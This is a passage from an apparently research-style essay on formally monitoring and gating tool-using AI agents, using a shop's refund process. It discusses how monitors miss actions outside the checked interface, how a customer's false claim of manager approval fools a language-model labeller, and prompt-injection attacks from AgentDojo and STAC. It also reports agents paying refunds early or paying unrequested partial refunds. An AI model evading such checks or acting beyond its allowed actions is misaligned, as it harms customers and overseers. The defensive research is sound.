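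A monitor that reads one trace at a time can't detect violations of a rule that requires pairs of traces to agree, unless it risks false alarms. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves this. Any trace agrees with itself, so a system that could produce only that trace would satisfy the rule. Flagging the trace would then be a false alarm, so a monitor that never raises false alarms can't flag any single trace and misses every violation.

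HyperLTL, an extension of temporal logic that can refer to several traces at once, can express such rules. *OmegaHyper* (2026) notes that a program can decide whether a finite-state system satisfies them, though the computation required grows extremely fast with each switch between "for every trace" and "there is a trace". The nationality rule has no such switch, but a language model doesn't come with a small table of states to analyse. The shop would instead run the agent repeatedly on pairs of records that differ only in nationality. Because the model's answers may vary even when the record stays the same, these tests can give statistical evidence but not proof.

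Prevention may be easier. Pandey and colleagues point out that an agent can't base a decision on information it never receives, so the shop could remove the nationality field before the agent sees the record. A name or an address may still reveal much the same information.

Clarkson and Schneider's other main example is a limit on mean response time over all executions. A slow refund may be acceptable if most refunds are fast, so no single case decides whether the shop meets its target. Joining all the cases into one log helps here, because MFOTL with aggregation can check an average over that log. It doesn't help with nationality, because the shop may never have had two customers who differed only in nationality.

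A rule that customers must always be able to reach a human is also difficult to express in logics of this kind. De Giacomo and Vardi note that these logics describe what happens in a run, not what was possible. If nobody asked for a human, the trace can't show whether asking would have worked.

### Rules about meaning

A formula can enforce a rule such as "do not mislead the customer" by forbidding an event called `misled`, but a person or model has to read the message and decide whether that event occurred. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent runs through MonPoly, and they place rules about the meaning of free text outside what such monitoring can cover. *TellOnce* (2026), a system that turns users' corrections of coding agents into lasting rules, uses a program to check some directly computable rules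 and a language model to check those that need interpretation. If it can't validate any automatic check for a rule, it keeps the rule only as guidance.

One objection is that the rules that matter most are ones that checks on the sequence of tool calls cannot enforce. A shop wants its agent to be honest, to judge complaints fairly and to recognise when a customer is in real difficulty, and a correct sequence of tool calls guarantees none of this. Cao and colleagues found some support for this objection in GPT-5's apparently successful airline runs, where only a minority of the errors were actions that broke policy.

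But many breaches that cost money are plain errors of order or data. *CXBench* (2026), a test of customer-service agents, includes 53 hard rules covering, for example, the order of events, permission to use a tool, and whether the submitted details match the ones the customer confirmed. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applied formal rules to airline and retail agents, and the blocked actions included ones with missing verification or consent, wrong refund arguments and incomplete lists of items. Formal rules can therefore catch mistakes agents actually make, and a shop can use them to stop unapproved refunds even if it hasn't formalised honesty. This evidence doesn't establish what share of the total harm such mistakes cause.

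Using a language model to check every rule would also reduce accuracy on the rules that a program can check. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into gates, compared its program with a language model acting as judge. In 30 of their 77 disagreements, the judge was wrong about a structural clause. The judge also flagged 14 actions under clauses that the program's rules left out. Some of these, such as a changed destination and a price that the agent had not recalculated, could still be caught by adding rules that compare data. Another, a cancellation for a reason the insurance did not cover, depends on what the customer said.

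Rules of that last sort can often be split into two steps. A model or parser reads the customer's reason and records it as a value, and an exact rule then determines what the agent may do given that value. The rule is only as reliable as the reading, but judgement is needed only to decide what the customer's reason is.

A program can check parts of even a rule like "do not mislead". Elkoussy and Perez require every identifier, file path and number in an agent's answer to appear in an earlier tool result. In the shop, a similar rule would catch an invented order number, and a stricter one could require the refund amount in the message to equal the amount paid out. Neither rule would catch an agent that correctly states the amount of a partial refund but doesn't mention that the customer was entitled to a full refund.

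## Turning calls, results and messages into events

A rule that compares the refund amount in a message with the amount paid works only if the labelling step records both amounts correctly. Every formula so far depends on this step in the same way, because the monitor checks only what the step records. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) defines labelling as a function that takes all the agent's inputs and outputs so far and returns the set of events that are true at that point. The function needs the whole history because some events depend on what came before. For example, a customer's second refund request may look exactly like the first, so the history is needed to tell them apart.

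The proof that the monitor's verdicts are correct assumes that the labelling never records an event that did not happen and never omits a relevant one. For an agent with tools, this means that every consequential action has to go through the interface that the checker observes, and the recorded events have to match what happened.

### Covering every action

Security engineers call the first requirement complete mediation. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) places its checker at the tool boundary, between the agent and the software behind its tools. A component called a connector translates each call and response into typed fields that identify the actor, the action, and the resource and records involved. If the connector omits a tool or a field, no rule can refer to it, so the company has to block that path or control it some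 other way. Hiding a tool from the agent's list isn't enough if the agent can still call it.

Suppose the shop also gives its agent a web browser for tracking parcels, and the browser is logged in to the payment provider's admin page, where the agent can pay a refund. If it does, the connector detects a page visit, but the labelling step has no event for that, so the state machine stays in Ready. The simplest remedy is to keep the payment credential away from the agent, so that only the `refund` tool can pay. Millstone and colleagues also keep credentials behind the boundary.

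*Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor at this level sees only the actions that an agent declares. A tool called `run_tests`, for example, may also delete files. *AgentBouncer* (2026) therefore intercepts system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system, and decides on each one before it takes effect. This covers more actions, but a system call shows only that a program opened a connection or wrote to a file, so it would be hard to recover a business action such as "refund €140 on order 4417" from it.

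Claims of full coverage need checking too. *Governed MCP* (2026), which puts a gate for agents' tools inside an operating system, first claimed to cover all 123 paths from agent to system, but withdrew the claim after an automated count found 59 paths, 43 of them covered. All tool calls did pass through the gate. Timing can also leave gaps. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that in five of six agent frameworks, pausing one action for approval did not hold back other actions in the same step.

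### An approval that never happened

The second requirement can fail even if every call passes the checker. Suppose a customer who wants €140 back writes, "I spoke to someone yesterday and the manager is fine with it." The shop's labelling step uses a language model to look for approvals in the conversation, and it takes this sentence for one:

| What happened | Event recorded | State |
|---|---|---|
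| The agent confirms the customer's identity | `identify` | Identified |
| It opens the order | `look_up` | Ready |
| The customer writes that the manager is fine with it | `approve` | Approved |
| The agent pays €140 | `refund_large` | Paid |
| It tells the customer | `notify` | Told |
| It closes the case | `close` | Closed |

The recorded trace satisfies all six of the shop's formulas. Without the false `approve`, the state machine would have reached "breach" at the payment. The machine is correct, so inspecting it could not reveal this fault.

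If untrusted text can influence evidence, the evidence is unreliable no matter who or what reads it. The shop should therefore record `approve` only when its approval system returns an employee's decision on the right payment. The production system that Millstone and colleagues describe ties each approval to the exact call on hold, the person who decided and the version of the policy. *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorising agents' actions, uses up an approval when the agent acts on it. Its monitor doesn't check whether the reviewer judged correctly, so the event can show only that an entitled person approved.

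For payments, the checker needs the proposed call to decide whether to allow it, and the payment system's response to decide which state the case is in afterwards. It can't wait for the response before allowing the call, because it has to decide before the payment is made. But if the labelling step records `refund_large` as soon as the agent makes the call, the machine moves to Paid and forbids a second attempt, even if the payment then fails. The customer would get no refund, and the agent may tell them that the money is on its way.

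### Replaying recorded runs through MonPoly

Kekatos and colleagues measured how a formal monitor performs on records that weren't designed for it. They replayed other researchers' published agent runs through MonPoly, the monitor for MFOTL. One set came from AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. In its attacked runs, somebody has planted an instruction in the data the agent reads. The other set, STAC, contains 483 attacks, each a chain of tool calls that look harmless individually until the last one causes harm.

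They wrote five generic rules, one for each type of risky action: destroying something, switching off a protection, paying money, sending data out, and changing a device or setting. Each rule requires an earlier approval. The labelling step assigned types by looking for keywords in tool names, so `send_money` counted as a payment. For AgentDojo, the main results come from runs of GPT-4o without any defence:

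| Recorded runs | Attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 71.8% | no benign runs in the set |
| AgentDojo, all four areas | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| AgentDojo, banking only | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| AgentDojo, travel only | 16.5% | 11.1% |

The AgentDojo figures cover only successful attacks. In 52.4% of these, a rule fired before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it fired at that call. The benign sample has only 123 runs, so the true rate behind the 29.3% flagged could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 38%. Even so, the banking result is poor, because the rules flagged 19 of 24 legitimate runs and were only about 1.2 times as likely to flag a successful attack as a legitimate run.

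The monitoring software was not at fault. Kekatos and colleagues ran the STAC rules through four monitors, including one with a machine-checked algorithm, and all four flagged the same 347 chains. The difficulty lay in the records. In simplified form, the payment rule is:

G(`pay` → ONCE `approve`)

None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval event. ONCE `approve` is therefore false everywhere, and the rule reduces to G ¬`pay`, which forbids all payments. A list of forbidden keywords would give the same verdicts. Most banking tasks involve moving money, so the rules flagged most of them. The records also lack timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to test rules with time limits.

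More detail in the record did help. For banking, a new payment rule flagged a payment only if the recipient had not appeared in earlier account data. Compared with the old rule, it reduced flags on benign runs from 44.0% to 24.0%, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The new rule depends on the history of the case, so it cannot be expressed as a list of keywords.

The study also shows how easily labelling goes wrong. The keyword list for approvals originally included `ack`, short for "acknowledge". Because "Slack" contains the same letters, 595 calls to tools such as `invite_user_to_slack` counted as approvals and kept every later rule in the same run from firing. Another keyword, `transaction`, caused tools that only list past transactions to be labelled as payments. Correcting these errors raised overall detection from 61.6% to 70.1%. The corrected keywords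 still gave the wrong type for 7 of 54 tool names that the researchers had labelled by hand.

### What a record needs to contain

Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event. Existing benchmarks supply the tool and action and, in some runs, the object and recipient. In the shop, the fields would make these checks possible:

| Fields | What the shop could check |
|---|---|
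| `timestamp` | Whether an approval is at most 24 hours old |
| `actor`, `approval_id` | Who approved, and whether the agent has already used that approval |
| `tool`, `action`, `object`, `recipient` | Whether the approval and the payment concern the same order and customer |
| `state_before`, `state_after` | Whether the money actually left the account |
| `source`, `trust_domain` | Whether a bank account number came from the shop's own records or from a message |
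| `session_id` | Whether the shop knew the recipient before this conversation |

The list has no field for the amount, which the shop would have to add to tie each approval to a particular sum.

Extra fields don't help if the process never produces the information to fill them. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone, so nobody can approve a proposed action. Kekatos and colleagues compared this with τ-bench, where the simulated customer can reply throughout. In 52.5% of τ-bench's 1,980 recorded runs, the customer gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything. But none of the benchmark's 26 tools is an approval tool, so these permissions exist only as sentences in the conversation. That may be good enough for a customer's consent to a new flight, but for a manager's approval it raises the same problem as in the refund example.

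### Facts the agent never sees

An event can be accurate but omit information needed to check whether an action was permitted. Suppose Dana approves a refund through the proper system, but she moved to another department last week and is no longer allowed to approve anything. The `approve` event correctly records what she did, but her change of department is recorded in the staff directory.

Wu and Gong (2026) study such cases in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*. A policy-invisible violation is an action that the user asked for and that looks appropriate in context, but that breaks a rule because of facts the agent cannot see. In one example, a user asks the agent to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the folder's three files contains guidance on pay that only HR and managers may read. HR had put it there temporarily, and neither its name nor its location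 shows that it is restricted.

Their benchmark, PhantomPolicy, has 60 risky cases and 60 similar safe ones. They ran five models on all 120 and reviewed the 600 traces by hand. Each model broke the rule in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. The prompt told the agents to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably raised these figures. Adding the organisation's general rules to the prompt, but not the facts about particular people and files, cut violations from 95.3% to 40.7% overall. Violations fell to 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano.

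Wu and Gong then tested two checkers on the completed traces. One searched outgoing content for signs such as sums of money or words like "salary". The other, Sentinel, used a graph of the organisation's people, documents and projects, with attributes such as who may read a file and whether a contact is still active. Sentinel treats each proposed action as a change to a copy of this graph and checks whether the changed copy breaks any of seven rules. It also records what the agent has read, so it can block an email to a partner if the agent opened a confidential report earlier in the session.

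| Checker | Accuracy | Share of violations caught |
|---|---|---|
| Searches the visible content | 68.8% | 40.1% |
| Sentinel, with the organisation's data | 93.0% | 87.8% |

Sentinel raised only five false alarms. However, Wu and Gong wrote both the cases and the organisational data, and they made sure the data contained every fact needed. A real company's directory has gaps and old entries. In one test, Sentinel caught every violation when the graph was complete. When Wu and Gong removed people and documents from the graph at random, it caught 86.8% of violations with 90% of the entries left and 51.6% with half of them left. Removing only the labels that separate internal from external people and documents reduced the figure to 40%.

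The shop should therefore make `approve` depend on a staff directory lookup at the time of approval. The agent doesn't need to see the directory, and a checker outside the model can use personnel data that the shop would never put in a prompt.

### Labels from fields and labels from a language model

A deterministic labeller reads structured fields and always gives the same label for the same input. If the payment system returns "settled" for order 4417, a short program can record `refund_large` without interpreting anything. A deterministic labeller can also compare stored data before and after a run. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) uses this method to identify unauthorised changes without a language model.

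The fields often don't exist, though. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count of 1,856 tools on popular open-source servers, of which only 234 declared the structure of their output. For the rest, somebody has to write and maintain a translation, or a language model has to read the text. In *MENTOR*, Anand and colleagues (2026) use a language model that picks from a short fixed list of labels, though they note that this makes their checker less predictable.

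Alamdari and colleagues found that language models can be good at labelling the steps in an agent's log. They collected logs of agents delivering packages, cooking and doing science experiments in simulated environments, then compared ways of finding rule violations in the logs. A language model that judged the whole log did worse than one that only labelled each step while a formal monitor checked the rules. Even small models used as labellers beat the largest models used as judges. Giving the judges correct labels for every step didn't reliably help them, which suggests that their main difficulty was keeping track of order over time.

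This is good evidence for using a formal monitor once the labels exist, but weaker evidence that a model could label the shop's conversations safely. The simulated environments' output shows fairly plainly what happened at each step, while a customer may have a reason to make a refund sound approved. A labeller that is right on 99% of steps, with independent errors, also gets all 20 steps of a case right only about 82% of the time. A single false `approve` stays in the machine's state until the agent acts on it.

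Deterministic labels can also be wrong, and they are wrong in the same way every time. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a pipeline that marked reviewed contracts as compliant if their metadata lacked a particular string, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. An agent that correctly reported missing tax clauses lost marks for a false alarm. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) found that some models noticed a corrupted tool result and replaced it without calling the tool again, so a detector that looked for a second call recorded no check. Labels for whether a model had verified a result were the least reliable under human review, with an agreement score of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

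I would use fields for every event that allows a payment, and a model only where the meaning of a message matters, such as the customer's reason for returning an item. The shop also has to decide what happens when a label is missing, and the safe choice depends on the rule. A missing `approve` only delays a refund until someone looks into it. But if the labelling step misses a report that a bank account was stolen, the rule against paying that account never applies and the refund goes through. For that rule, the gate should require the fraud check to pass before it allows the payment.

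## Monitoring and blocking while the agent runs

The third premise of the argument is that the checker can stop a breach before it takes effect. To do that, it has to evaluate an unfinished trace after the agent proposes a call and before the software executes it. Even with a perfect record of events, a checker that reads the trace the next morning can only alert the shop to an unapproved refund that has already gone out.

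### Three verdicts on an unfinished trace

Runtime verification is the checking of a running system against a formal rule. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, give a monitor three possible verdicts, which depend on how the trace so far could continue:

- **Violated for good**: no continuation satisfies the rule. The trace so far is a "bad prefix".
- **Satisfied for good**: every continuation satisfies the rule. The trace so far is a "good prefix".
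- **Undecided**: some continuations satisfy the rule and others break it.

Their definitions are for traces that never end. A refund case does end, so here a continuation is any finite series of further events, including none. Some undecided traces would satisfy the rule if they stopped now and others would not, and a shop would want to tell them apart. *Monitoring Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics* (2020) describes a scheme with four verdicts that makes this distinction.

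The table shows the verdicts for the permitted €140 refund. The approval rule is ¬`refund_large` W `approve`, and the notification rule is G(`refund` → (¬`close` U `notify`)).

| Latest event | Approval rule | Notification rule | All six rules together |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | undecided, met so far | undecided, met so far | undecided, not yet met |
| `identify` | undecided, met so far | undecided, met so far | undecided, not yet met |
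| `look_up` | undecided, met so far | undecided, met so far | undecided, not yet met |
| `approve` | satisfied for good | undecided, met so far | undecided, not yet met |
| `refund_large` | satisfied for good | undecided, not yet met | undecided, not yet met |
| `notify` | satisfied for good | undecided, met so far | undecided, not yet met |
| `close` | satisfied for good | undecided, met so far | undecided, met so far |

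Once `approve` is in the trace, no later event can break the approval rule. If `refund_large` occurs without approval, the verdict on that rule becomes "violated for good". The verdict on the notification rule alone is never final, because another refund could always follow. Even the verdict on all six rules together is not final after `close`, because any further event would break the rule that nothing follows `close`. It becomes final only when the shop's software ends the case and accepts no more events.

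Bauer and colleagues construct such monitors automatically. They translate the rule into one state machine and its negation into another, and mark the states in each machine from which an acceptable continuation still exists. The monitor runs both machines in parallel. It reports "violated for good" if the rule's machine has no acceptable continuation left, and "satisfied for good" if the negation's machine has none.

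In the worst case, the monitor's size grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length, but this seems to matter little in practice. Bauer and colleagues tried 97 formulas from a published collection of specifications, and for 54 of them the number of states was in the same range as the formula's length. For the other 43, the monitor had a single state that always returned "undecided", because only an endless trace could satisfy or violate those formulas. The Declare response constraint, G(`refund` → F `notify`), behaves the same way while a case is running, because a missing notification can still arrive and a further refund can always require another.

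### Splitting a rule into two parts

The rules a gate can enforce are mostly safety rules, such as the approval rule. The notification rule mixes a safety rule with an obligation. A case that stops right after the payment breaks it but could still be repaired, whereas a case that closes without a notification is beyond repair. Since ¬`close` U `notify` means the same as (¬`close` W `notify`) ∧ F `notify`, the rule splits exactly into two:

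- G(`refund` → (¬`close` W `notify`)): after a refund, the agent doesn't close the case before it has notified the customer. This is a safety rule.
- G(`refund` → F `notify`): after a refund, a notification comes at some point. This is an obligation.

A gate can enforce the first of these by refusing `close` until `notify` has happened.

### What refusing a call can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that a mechanism can enforce only safety rules if all it can do is watch a program's steps and stop the program. Such a mechanism has access only to the current trace, so it can't enforce rules that compare traces, such as the one about customers' nationality. It also can't predict what the program will do. If it let a trace that breaks the rule continue because a later event might repair the breach, the program could stop before that event and leave the breach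 unrepaired. The mechanism therefore has to reject every trace that breaks the rule at any point, and it must do so after a finite number of steps. The rules that meet all these conditions are the safety rules.

In one of Schneider's examples, a seller has taken a customer's money. A mechanism can block every action except delivering the service, but the seller can still do nothing. Similarly, the gate can refuse `close` after a refund so that no case closes with the customer uninformed, but the shop's agent can still stop making calls and leave the case in Paid.

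Refusing `close` is still worth doing because it keeps the unfinished case open. An ordinary program can then list the cases that have been in Paid for an hour and pass them to an employee. If the agent could close these cases, they would look complete.

The gate also cannot enforce some safety rules. Suppose the shop promises to notify customers within two hours of a refund. This is a safety rule because a breach happens at a definite moment and nobody can repair it afterwards. But the breach happens because time passes, so the gate has no call to refuse. Schneider makes this point about deadlines in general, and adds that a limit counted in the program's own steps would be enforceable, because stopping the program also stops the count.

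Most gates for agents refuse a single call and let the agent try something else, which is milder than stopping the run. Schneider also considered this option and found that it doesn't change which rules a mechanism can enforce.

### Adding actions as well as refusing them

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, asked what a mechanism could enforce if it had more powers, and described four kinds. In the table, the agent has paid a refund and tries to close the case without notifying the customer:

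| Mechanism | Powers | What it could do in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation automaton | Stops the run | Stop the agent, so the customer hears nothing |
| Suppression automaton | Stops the run or drops single actions | Refuse `close` and let the agent continue |
| Insertion automaton | Stops the run or adds actions | Send the notification, then allow `close` |
| Edit automaton | Stops the run, drops actions or adds them | Hold back the payment from the start until a notification is ready |

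A monitor that can add actions as well as block them can also enforce obligations. If the shop's software sends a standard message as soon as a refund payment succeeds, every customer hears about the refund, whatever the agent does next. Giving the duty to a conventional program in this way is probably the best solution for routine steps, and the agent can still add a personal message.

A monitor can't supply some missing steps, such as an employee's decision to approve a refund, much as Ligatti and colleagues' monitors can't produce passwords or secret keys they don't have. If the monitor instead holds the payment back until the agent tells the customer it went through, the agent can't send that message, because it doesn't yet know that the payment went through. For interactive programs like this, Ligatti and colleagues define a stricter standard, "precise enforcement", under which the mechanism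 must let each action of a permitted trace through before it considers the next.

An enforcement mechanism must be sound, meaning that everything it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of traces that already obeyed the rule. A gate that refuses every call is sound but useless, so an evaluation of a gate has to count the permitted calls it blocks as well as the breaches it prevents.

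### Agent-C: asking a solver before each call

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent-C, a gate that works on tool calls while the model is generating them. Agent-C uses an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that takes a logical formula about things such as numbers and text and searches for values that make it true. The solver returns "satisfiable" if it finds such values and "unsatisfiable" if it proves that none exist.

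In Agent-C's rule language, the shop's approval rule would look roughly like this:

`Before(refund(order=o1, amount=a1), a1 > 100, approve(order=o2, amount=a2), o1 == o2 && a1 == a2)`

It requires that before any refund above €100 there was an approval for the same order and amount. Suppose the agent has identified the customer and looked up order 4417, and now begins a call to refund €140 without approval. Agent-C takes these steps:

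1. **Parse the call.** It reads the tool's name and arguments from the model's output and checks their types, for example that the amount is a number.
2. **Query the state.** It runs read-only functions that the tools' developers have supplied. One such function reports whether the customer paid for the order with the payment method that the refund would go to.
3. **Test the extended trace.** It adds the proposed call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into one formula. The solver then looks for a complete trace that begins with these three events and satisfies every rule. The approval would have to come before the third event, but the first two are `identify` and `look_up`, and no later event can change that. The formula is unsatisfiable.
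4. **Regenerate.** Agent-C discards the call and has the model produce another. If it has access to the model's token probabilities, as with open-weight models, it can go back to the start of the tool name and continue from there. With closed models it has to prompt again from the beginning. After a set number of failed attempts, it gives the model an error message with possible reasons.

Agent-C rejects a call if it would make the trace a bad prefix for all the rules together. A refund with a proper approval passes even if the customer hasn't been notified yet, because the solver can place a `notify` later in the trace. That later event may depend on someone else's cooperation. Shields address this problem.

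When the model stops calling tools, Agent-C checks whether the rules allow the trace to end there. If a notification is still missing, the run ends with an error status. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends without this error complies with the rules. Agent-C can therefore report an unmet obligation but can't fulfil it, as one would expect from Schneider's result.

They tested Agent-C on τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, plus 34 tasks of their own in which the simulated customer wants something forbidden. Conformance, the share of runs that kept to the rules, rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The two starting figures combine quite different results:

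| Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 without Agent-C | GPT-5 without Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Retail, ordinary | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| Airline, ordinary | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| Retail, forbidden request | 23.5% | 70.6% |
| Airline, forbidden request | 47.1% | 78.4% |

On ordinary retail tasks, the gate had fairly little to correct in these models' actions. Most of the gap was in the airline tasks and, especially for Sonnet, in conversations with customers who pressed for something they weren't entitled to.

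Utility also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Kamath and colleagues count a task towards utility only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule, so some of the gain may come from tasks the agent would otherwise have completed correctly by breaking one. With the open model Qwen3-32B, Agent-C's utility on airline tasks was 35.8%, slightly below the 38.7% for AgentSpec, an earlier rule checker that let more violations through. With Agent-C, Qwen3-32B also took about 44% longer per ordinary task than it did with no gate.

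A sound checker will reach 100% on whatever rules it enforces, so the 100% figure can't show whether the formal rules are the right ones. One τ-bench policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues' formula accepts the original method or any payment method whose identifier contains the text "gift_card". This would allow a refund to somebody else's gift card unless the refund tool rejects it.

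The labelling problem also affects customer consent. Some airline and retail actions need the customer's explicit confirmation, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which the agent calls to record it. If the agent calls this tool when the customer hasn't confirmed, the trace still passes.

### Four short checks for an airline

A gate can work without a solver. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote four short functions that read a proposed call and the current database, then allow the call or reject it with a reason. They tested the functions on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed call, even if the written policy forbids it.

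This matters because an agent can fail without the agent or an operator being able to tell from the tools' responses. With gpt-4o-mini, a cheap older model, 78% of the failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool returning an error. Some of those failures may not have breached policy, since an agent can also make a permitted change that is wrong.

With the four gates, the model's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the share of tasks it completed in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 new runs per task and found almost the same gain in success rate, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

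They then compared each blocked call with the correct solution, to see whether the gate should have blocked it:

| Gate | What it blocks | Calls blocked | Rightly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that isn't eligible | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Read before write | Changing a record the agent hasn't read | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage | Wrong prices for bags, or removing bags | 42 | 2 (5%) |
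| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

The cancellation gate accounts for nearly all of the improvement. When Reddy and colleagues removed gates one at a time, only removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate. The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of 42 cases, although it is just as deterministic as the others and reads the same database. An audit like this takes little effort, and a company should run one before it lets a new gate refuse real customers' requests.

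The cancellation gate works so well because it takes the facts from the database, so a customer's false claims can't influence it. In one task, the customer lies about the booking to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gate handled this task correctly in 16 of 16 runs, while those without it did so in at most 1 in 16.

If a gate crashes, Reddy and colleagues' software lets the call through. That avoids false refusals in an experiment, but for payments the shop should hold the call until someone has looked at the fault.

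How much a gate helps depends on whether the tools already enforce the rules. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, the tools already refuse many forbidden calls and return an error. When gates were added there, successes fell from 40 to 37 out of 64. Chance could explain the difference, though a coding error in the gates also blocked some corrected second attempts. If the shop controls its refund tool, it can put the rule in the tool instead of adding a gate.

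The evidence for newer models is weaker. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same gates, but Reddy and colleagues ran each task only five times and didn't repeat the experiment. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. The gates blocked at least one call in 43 of 250 runs, so this model also attempted changes they forbid.

Part of the improvement may come from the reasons the gates return, which show the agent what to fix. Reddy and colleagues also used the same tasks to write and test the gates. They didn't try stating the gated rules more forcefully in the prompt, which would be the obvious simpler alternative.

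### Guidance compared with a sequence guard

Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They work for Skilder, a company whose product gives an agent tools in bundles called roles, so they have an interest in the result. They simulated both the tools and the authorisation layer.

In their scenario, a business customer wants a refund after an outage. Company policy says that the agent must first open a ticket, then offer a 30-day extension and, if the customer declines, a service credit. It may refund up to $500 only after the customer has turned down both offers. Every agent could retrieve this policy. In two of the set-ups, a sequence guard also refused the refund until the earlier steps had happened. Six models did the task five times in each set-up:

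| Set-up | Refund paid too early | Task completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All tools available, guidance only | 9 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| All tools available, with guard | 0 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Skilder roles, guidance only | 5 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Skilder roles, with guard | 0 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Coordinator and specialist agents, guidance only | 18 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

With the guard, no refund went out early in either set-up. The guard's effect on completed tasks is less clear. They rose from 20 to 27 in the plain set-up and fell from 25 to 24 in the one with Skilder's roles, though the smaller difference means little with 30 runs each. The plain set-up with the guard did best, so the protection came from the guard and didn't require Skilder's roles.

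An agent can act badly without breaking a rule. In another scenario, a customer asked for a $1,200 refund, and the system capped refunds at $500. The agent was supposed to pass the request on without paying anything. No refund above $500 went out in 60 runs, but in nine of them the agent paid a partial refund of $500 that nobody had asked for. To prevent this, Stettler and colleagues suggest adding a rule that requires a manager's approval or the customer's recorded acceptance.

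Agents also differ in how they respond when an action is blocked. In the outage scenario, the guard blocked a refund in 20 runs, and in 14 of those the agent then completed the missing steps and paid a valid refund. In one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, the gate kept blocking the agent, which never found a permitted plan and failed all five runs.

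## Shields: keeping a permitted way to finish

Agent-C may allow a call because its solver found a permitted ending, even if that ending depends on people the agent doesn't control. The fourth premise, that a permitted way to finish remains and the agent takes it, therefore needs a stricter check.

### A request that someone else can refuse

Suppose the shop replaces its `approve` tool with `open_request`, which asks the finance team to allow a refund above €100. The team answers with one of two events, `approve` or `refuse`, and a refusal is final. To keep requests from piling up unpaid, the shop adds a rule that an opened request must end in payment:

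G(`open_request` → F `refund_large`)

The agent has identified a customer, looked up the order and is about to open a request for €140. No rule forbids this. A monitor reports "undecided" because the team may still approve the request, and Agent-C would allow the call for the same reason. If the team refuses, the agent is stuck, because it can't pay without approval and can't close the case while the request is unpaid. The monitor reports "violated for good" only at this point, although the mistake was opening the request.

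A shield ensures that the agent always has a permitted way to finish. It treats the process as a game between the agent and its environment, meaning everything the agent doesn't control. The agent chooses calls, the environment chooses the answers, and the agent wins if the case reaches a permitted ending. A state is safe if the agent can win from it whatever the environment answers. The shield allows a call only if it leads to a safe state.

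A program can find the safe states by working backwards:

1. Mark Closed as safe.
2. Mark each state in which the agent moves and at least one call leads to a marked state.
3. Mark each state in which the environment moves and every possible answer leads to a marked state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round adds nothing.

The table applies this to the shop from Ready onwards. The last column adds a tool, `cancel_request`, which withdraws a refused request.

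| State | Who moves | Relevant moves | Marked safe | Marked safe with `cancel_request` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | nobody | none | at the start | at the start |
| Told | agent | `close` → Closed | round 1 | round 1 |
| Ready | agent | `close` → Closed, `open_request` → Waiting | round 1 | round 1 |
| Paid | agent | `notify` → Told | round 2 | round 2 |
| Approved | agent | `refund_large` → Paid | round 3 | round 3 |
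| Waiting | finance team | `approve` → Approved, `refuse` → Refused | never | round 3 |
| Refused | agent | `cancel_request` → Withdrawn, if the tool exists | never | round 2 |
| Withdrawn | agent | `close` → Closed | no such state | round 1 |

Without the new tool, Waiting is unsafe because one of the finance team's two answers leads to a dead end. The shield therefore blocks `open_request`, so no customer can receive a large refund. This is correct under the rules as written, because they require a payment that only the finance team can allow.

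Adding the tool isn't enough, because the rule would still demand payment after a cancellation. The shop also has to amend the rule:

G(`open_request` → F(`refund_large` ∨ `cancel_request`))

Now both of the team's answers leave a way to finish, and the shield allows the request.

The result depends on which answers the environment can give. If the team approved every request, the original rule would have been fine. If the team might never answer, Waiting becomes unsafe again unless the agent can also cancel an unanswered request. The table also assumes that payments go through. If a payment could fail permanently, the agent would need a way out of Approved too.

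### Shields in reinforcement learning

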